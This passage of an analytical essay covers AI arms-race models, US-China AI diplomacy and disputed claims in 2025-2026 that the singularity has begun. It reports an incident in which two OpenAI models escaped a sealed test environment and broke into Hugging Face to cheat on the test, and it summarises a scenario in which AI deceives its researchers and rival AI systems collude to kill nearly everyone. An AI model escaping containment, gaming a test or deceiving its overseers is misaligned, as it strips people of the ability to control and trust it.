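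Competition differs from the other two mechanisms. In the growth equation dI/dt = cI^p, rivals who spend more on research raise the constant c, but whether growth keeps speeding up depends on the exponent p. If p = 1.5, doubling c from 0.2 to 0.4 makes I become infinite in year 5 instead of year 10. If p = 0.5, the same doubling cuts the time needed for a thousandfold increase from 306 years to 153, but the percentage growth rate still falls. Competition could therefore hasten an intelligence explosion but not cause one, unless each advance made the rivals spend still more. They could keep increasing their spending only while they had the money and chips.

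### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of the danger to safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses four quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **µ** measures how much skill matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
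- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival's success.

Each team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0, it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

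Suppose that there are two teams, that neither knows anyone's capability, and that both have chosen the same safety s. Each then wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, there are two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. This costs it ε/2.

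Neither team has a reason to change its safety level once the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(2e), or at s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. Both would do better if both took full precautions, but then either could gain by reducing its own.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

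| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

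Surprisingly, information about capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a wider lead is safer. This partly supports people who want their own country to have a large lead, but only if the country uses that lead to be careful.

In the model, the contest ends when one team succeeds, and the teams cannot inspect one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reduce the risk by merging, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

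The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In this model, the prize might not exist, and losing control of AI could do more harm than winning would do good. Depending on the values assigned to these risks and rewards, both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the other races. A larger prize leaves less room for agreement. President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark about a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter" both describe the prize at its largest.

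### What the winner is supposed to gain

In 2024 and 2025, four American publications made rivalry with China central to the discussion. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that automated research could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage even over countries with nuclear weapons, because better sensors might find their hidden submarines and missile launchers. He expected the American government to take over the work through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

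Aschenbrenner likens the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. His example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed the Iraqi army while losing few of its own soldiers. He also cites the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec empire, and argues that they needed only better technology and more cunning, not godlike power.

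Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They agreed that the first state to control superintelligence might dominate the others, but expected its rivals to see this coming and sabotage the project. The rivals could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. The paper calls the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

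"AI 2027" (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario, not a proposal. Its fictional officials worry that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless against cyberattacks. The United States fears losing that lead, so it keeps going even after researchers find evidence that their AI is deceiving them. In one ending, the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal and then kill nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down in time and keep control. "AI 2027" predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater effect than the Industrial Revolution, but its politics, with spies, threats and arms-control talks, come from the Cold War.

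The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", made the more modest forecast that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compared the contest to the space race and promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. People have lived through each of these before, so the plan did not forecast a break with the past.

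### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough for one state or company to dominate the rest. Whether a head start becomes decisive depends on the kind of growth. Suppose two countries follow the same curve one year apart. The table divides the leader's value by the follower's for exponential growth, x = e^(0.1t), and hyperbolic growth, x = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

| Leader's year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
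|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 times ahead | 1.2 times ahead |
| 8 | 1.1 times ahead | 1.5 times ahead |
| 9 | 1.1 times ahead | 2 times ahead |
| 9.9 | 1.1 times ahead | 11 times ahead |

If AI capability grows exponentially at the same rate in two countries, the ratio between them stays constant. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States. If capability tripled every year in both countries, American systems would remain 1.7 to 1.9 times as capable as Chinese ones. A lead of a few months would become decisive only if growth accelerated sharply during those months, or if the leader crossed some threshold first, such as finding a weapon nobody could resist. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends largely on whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

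The historical comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from controlling eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The Spaniards in Mexico had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their enemies. The coalition of 1991 drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein's government in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

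Predicting a break with the past is also in tension with reasoning from past arms races. In each of the races used for comparison, people stayed in control of their weapons. Vinge thought competition made the singularity unavoidable, but he did not expect any country to win it by keeping control of the machines. He wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

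In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. He also asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Wang, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has similar doubts about control. In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he finds it "hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

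The comparisons are much more reliable for the period before a singularity. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, for example, depends on what today's governments fear and what they can sabotage. These are the same kind of governments that fought the Cold War, so their past behaviour is reasonable evidence of how they would approach a singularity, though very weak evidence of what the winner would have afterwards. "AI 2027" partly avoids this problem because neither country wins in its worse ending.

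### The nineteenth-century gap

If a few countries reach the singularity first, the break might initially divide them from the rest of the world. In *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme warned that AI could widen inequality between countries. The title alludes to what many historians call the "Great Divergence", the gap that opened between industrial countries and others in the nineteenth century. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*, Trump told a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI was the biggest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution.

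The gap between nations in the nineteenth century was enormous. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that average income in Britain was nearly three times China's in 1820 and about nine times China's in 1913. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. Many people in the countries that fell behind had not foreseen such a gap. In 1793 the Qianlong Emperor told Britain that China had no need of its manufactures. In 1842 Britain dictated peace terms to China after a war.

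This was a failure of prediction, but not a break in measurement or identity, since Maddison could put both countries' incomes on one scale and their people were equally human. The gap was not permanent either. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and by 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a modern war.

Japan had decades to catch up by sending students abroad and importing machinery, but a singularity might leave latecomers much less time. If output doubles every 15 years, a country that starts 50 years late produces a tenth as much as the leader. If it doubles every three months, as in the slower version of Hanson's next growth mode, a ten-month delay has the same effect.

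However, software is easier to copy than a steam engine. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind the United States, about twice its actual lag, if it could not follow closely. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and adopt techniques that American companies have already tested. Countries without chips, electricity or trained researchers could benefit much less from such copying. The gap might therefore be narrow among the leading powers and very wide between them and everyone else.

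### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and may provoke a real race. A real race would encourage developers to neglect safety and could lead to conflict between states. Even if somebody won safely, a small group might end up with far too much power.

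The Manhattan Project is a good example of a race against a rival that wasn't competing. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By 1942 the German army had given up hope of building one in time for the war, and Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The project continued anyway, and the United States used its bombs against Japan.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence, and that its policy focused on using AI throughout the economy. If so, the United States risked turning China into the competitor it feared.

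The evidence has since become more mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to take human-level AI seriously but not to be thinking much about superintelligence yet.

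The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, has treated an intelligence explosion as a danger rather than a prize. In November 2026 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for slower development, and some readers may read the warning as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. These reports weaken Ó hÉigeartaigh's case about Chinese companies more than his case about the government.

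American talk of a race may also be increasing Chinese distrust. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see both American calls to slow down and American refusals to do so as attempts to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which is not a neutral guide to opinion, but this is the kind of reaction that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

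### Attempts to slow the race

The tension between safety and rivalry became a practical question in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, and his main rivals at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind soon supported him. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

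1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access to their work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he also asked for tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. The New Indian Express points out that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. He seems to expect the case in the Leuven model where the leader pauses and the other side sprints. In the model, the other side stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

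An agreement would also need a way to check that both sides kept to it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's explosions, but not underground, where detection was harder. Amodei's model for a "speed limit" on self-improvement is SALT, the Cold War talks that capped numbers of missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would have to admit each other's inspectors or trust somebody else's.

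The two governments did begin to talk. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it was due to meet by November. The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the Chinese government's name for it, the "AI Dialogue". Both governments also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint), Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control.

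Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the same week, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

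Two American companies went further than their government. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that developers and the societies that regulate them can do much to make AI more or less dangerous, almost the opposite of Vinge's view. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, although smaller research projects continued. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

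Senior Chinese figures were unpersuaded. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Another speaker, Gong Ke, wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. By then it was unclear whether the dialogue and the incident channel were working, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen.

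Vinge would have expected this outcome, since each side acknowledges the danger and neither wants to fall behind. But his claim that restraint only lets somebody else get there first depends on the other side being able to advance just as well alone. ChinaTalk estimates that learning from American models and similar methods might be worth about six months of progress to China. If American companies kept each new model private for six months longer, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. This would no longer hold if Chinese companies stopped depending on American work, as they could if they had a model that improved itself.

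## Claims that the singularity has begun, 2025 to 2026

While governments and companies argued about whether to slow AI down, several people who build it said that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the fullest case in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on his blog. He wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started".

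His main reason was that people could already use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but accepted that it differed from a system that updates its own code without help. He also expected that robots would later build other robots.

Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, but the singularity lies further in, at the centre. Taken literally, Altman's opening means that people can no longer turn back from the singularity, not that they have reached it. Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman did not define the term.

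Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more careful. On 19 May 2026 he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", meaning that it was near but not yet reached. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he chose the ending deliberately, after debating it "back and forth" with his colleagues. A few weeks later, at an event transcribed by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said he thought people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills.

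At the same event he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he predicted a change 100 times greater than the Industrial Revolution, a figure that presumably comes from multiplying the two tens. The hundredfold increase would apply to the amount of change per year, not to the total change.

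By October Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he had long said five to ten years, and then three to five at the start of 2026. He has also proposed a test in which engineers would give an AI system only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905. The test would be hard to run, because the engineers would have to keep every later idea out of the training data, but it would be clear what counted as passing.

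Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to a post about recent advances, including an attack that month on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the platform to cheat on the test. The following week Musk added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That is weak evidence of a singularity, since pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for fifty years.

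Altman's best-known remark came three days after Musk's post, on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* called "How to Start a Startup". Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, places it about 17 minutes into the recording. The host had asked what drives the heads of technology companies. Altman replied, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "this is the moment". Yet The Indian Express reports that he also said no single moment could count as the tipping point. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, observes that Altman's claim was about a word rather than any new capability.

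### A singularity with a timetable

Vinge described the singularity as a point beyond which nobody could foresee what would happen. Altman wrote that it happens "bit by bit", and he expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". He wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. His account resembled Vinge's only on scientific discoveries, where he said it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

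Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but Kurzweil also drew a smooth curve, denied that it contained a rupture, and expected people to merge with their machines. Altman's essay describes "one smooth curve" and a "merge" that "happens slowly", so he is much closer to Kurzweil than to Vinge. Altman and Kurzweil differ mainly on the date. Kurzweil set the singularity for 2045, after decades of further growth, whereas Altman applied the word to the early part of the same curve.

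Altman's smooth curve, like Kurzweil's "knee", is a poor basis for saying that something has just begun. Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation but draws the opposite lesson, that feeling we are at a critical point is worthless as evidence. According to Axios, Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential", which at least doesn't imply a threshold.

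Release dates show how easily people can read a threshold into a trend. Shivam reports that 444 days separated Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from Claude Opus 4, and that the company's next two leading models followed after gaps of 186 and 73 days. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before. If that had continued, the remaining gaps would have added up to 49 days, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models in that time. Instead, the gap in 2026 has averaged about 60 days. Companies also decide what counts as a new model, so frequent releases need not mean large improvements.

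The gradual definition also makes the claim hard to refute. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people can treat each new capability as another sign that the change has arrived. The fact that ordinary life continues doesn't count against the claim either, since Altman expects it to continue.

People have also disagreed about whether the change will be gentle. Altman ended his essay by hoping to pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", and on the podcast he called the singularity "hugely positive". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi objected in 2025 that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman later moved towards this view. After the Hugging Face attack, he said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business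 Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### Altman's forecasts for 2026

In his essay, Altman makes one forecast for 2026, that it "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". This came true in mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. Axios reports that OpenAI claimed its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science.

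In late November, thezvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the proof is correct, as long as the code states the right theorem.

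However, the forecast was easier to fulfill than it looks. In May 2025, a month before Altman's essay, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system could multiply certain 4 × 4 tables of numbers in 48 multiplications, which was arguably already a novel insight. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49. Success in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, is also weaker evidence about biology or economics.

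Altman's next forecast is not yet due. He wrote that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world", which The Indian Express overstated as a prediction that such robots would be commonplace by then.

At an Amazon conference on 1 December 2026, Altman said that few people had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 what people expect AI to do "will just have totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). This prediction is much vaguer than his 2025 forecasts, because it doesn't say what people will expect.

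Altman's success in predicting 2026 counts against a singularity in Vinge's sense. If humanity had passed a limit of prediction by June 2025, as his opening line suggests, nobody should have been able to predict the following year. He could answer that prediction is still fairly easy so soon after the start and will get harder. That may be right, but it would mean the break in prediction hasn't happened yet.

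### What the critics answered

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI consciousness as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Shivam reports that in March 2026 Huang had said AGI was effectively here already. The two views are consistent, since matching human intelligence is different from setting off runaway improvement.

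The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had said what they meant. News reports of Altman's remark support him, because they supplied definitions of their own, and these differ:

- ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes a threshold at which the technology can improve itself.
- Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* requires AI to outpace human intelligence and become difficult to control.
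- Axios requires only that machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

The claim could be true under the last definition and false under the second. But the last definition may be too broad. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and programmers have done so for as long as they have had compilers.

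In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus considered several definitions of the singularity and found that none had been met. People have not merged with AI, and he thought they could still see some way into the future. No one has built the machine Good described, which would surpass every person at everything. Marcus had once listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human experts should manage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. By his count that summer, current systems could do no more than two, though mathematical results from the autumn might raise the number.

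His answer about control is less convincing. He argued that people could switch AI off whenever they liked, and that a human at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Both points are fair, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Al Jazeera that the attack went on for several days before OpenAI's staff realised the models had reached the open internet. Being able to switch AI off doesn't help while nobody knows it is necessary. Of the people Shivam quotes, only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He told Business Insider that AI had already "slipped from our control". The attack was a temporary loss of control over two systems, which is serious but far less than the end of human control over technology.

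Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he didn't believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. He noted that Altman had recently said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This objection is strong if the singularity means AI that improves itself without people, but Altman can avoid it by choosing a weaker definition, in which the singularity happens gradually. Yampolskiy, who argues that people will be unable to predict a superintelligence, was equally unimpressed by Altman's claim, saying that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

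Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter raise two deeper objections in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The first is that today's models cannot learn while they run. Engineers fix a model's internal settings during training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterwards as before. This is true, but Good's argument only requires a machine to design a better successor, which a model with fixed settings could do. Their second objection, that people still start and direct every round of training, is stronger.

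They also object that humans and machines are not climbing a "single ladder" of intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. The two sceptics are making a real claim of incomparability, which futurists rarely do.

If they are right, nobody can rank machines in general above or below people. The ranking would become clear only if AI came to do better at every task, just as a society that scores higher on all of Morris's components is more developed however he weights them. People still lead at some tasks, but the number is shrinking. On ARC-AGI, which tests whether a system can teach itself new skills, Live Science reports that the best model scored 30.2 percent in July 2026, while humans score close to 100. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7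 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions.

### Crossing a horizon without noticing

Bostrom did not endorse the claim that the singularity had begun, but he suggested that people might not notice if it had. He told Business Insider that entering the singularity might be like falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, partly because they do not keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

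The comparison is physically accurate for large black holes, where gravity changes so gradually at the horizon that a traveller would feel nothing. It is therefore a valid reply to the objection that the singularity cannot have begun because life still seems normal. But it gives no reason to think the singularity has begun, because a traveller nowhere near a black hole would also notice nothing.

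Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, so a traveller who knew the distance to the centre could work out when the crossing took place. Nobody has a comparable theory of society for calculating how much automation or computing puts a civilisation past the point of no return.

Even so, people living through the period can partly test the claim. A horizon is a point of no return, so one test is to try to go back. If the leading companies and governments stopped developing more capable AI for ten years, that would show that nobody had crossed a horizon in 2025. Failing to stop would prove much less, because people may be able to stop and still choose not to.

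The traveller also wouldn't stay unaware for long. Someone who fell into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would reach its centre about a minute at most after crossing the horizon, and would feel the pull of gravity grow violent on the way. If society has crossed a similar horizon, the effects should eventually become unmistakable. Bostrom's claim can therefore be tested later, and it becomes empty only if its supporters keep postponing the test. Altman has given them a rough deadline by writing that the 2030s are likely to be "wildly different from any time that has come before".

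### Society in late 2026

The economy is the easiest place to look for a break with the past. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow 3.1 percent in 2026, below the average of 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019. At 3.1 percent a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Even at twice that rate, doubling would take more than eleven years. In Hanson's next growth mode, output would double within months. ABC News notes that American economic growth has come to depend on heavy spending on AI. This resembles earlier investment booms, such as the railway boom.

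The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Al Jazeera cites a March 2026 report in which Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI. But in 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. The two findings are compatible because firms can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, and graduates who take other jobs or return to university do not count as unemployed.

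Some employers have also changed their minds. ABC News reports that companies in industries from technology to airlines attributed thousands of recent job cuts to AI. Marcus quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which executives say they now need to add staff because of AI's costs and limitations, and some want to rehire people they laid off.

Economists can still explain these developments with existing theory. The Stanford economists found that young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where AI tends to replace the worker's tasks rather than help with them. Economists have used the same distinction to explain the effects of earlier machines. Rehiring by employers who found AI expensive is also consistent with textbook economics. Existing theory would fail if, for example, wages and output moved in ways that no model fitted to earlier decades could reproduce, even after economists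 had allowed for cheaper machines.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In 2025 nearly nine in ten organisations told the consultancy McKinsey that they regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. That summer, fewer than one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it to produce goods or services. McKinsey's sample also contains many large companies, whereas most American firms are small. Adoption has risen since then, but firms that use AI do not necessarily gain from it, and some executives have reported no effect on their firms' productivity.

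The number of people using AI has changed fastest. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July 2026, according to Al Jazeera, or about one person in nine worldwide, less than four years after its release. The internet reached a billion users about 14 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991. Only about 50 million people pay for ChatGPT, roughly one user in eighteen.

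There is no sign yet of a break in identity. The hundreds of millions of people who type questions into a chatbot are still the same kind of being as people who typed them into a search engine in 2020. Altman expects that some people will eventually "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces.

Most of these figures can therefore be compared with older ones. The table shows how well each comparison works now and what would make it impossible.

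| Figure | Comparable with 2020 or 1990? | What would end the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of economic output | Yes, with both | Machines trade mainly with one another, and people buy too little for prices to show what the output is worth to them |
| Share of people in work | Yes, with both | So few people need wages that having a job says little about how someone lives |
| Share of firms using AI | Roughly with 2020, hardly with 1990 | Every firm uses AI, or many firms have no human staff |
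| Users of AI chatbots | No, but internet users are a reasonable substitute | AI agents, not people, hold a large share of the accounts |

Some of these comparisons are already imperfect. Statisticians who compare today's output with that of 1990 have to estimate what a smartphone would have been worth then, since nobody could buy one. They have dealt with new products this way for decades, and the errors make the growth figures less exact but not meaningless.

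User counts will probably be the first statistic to become unreliable, long before population or employment figures. AI agents already browse websites and operate other software for people, and one person can run hundreds of them. If companies can no longer tell which accounts belong to people, user counts will stop measuring how many people use a product.
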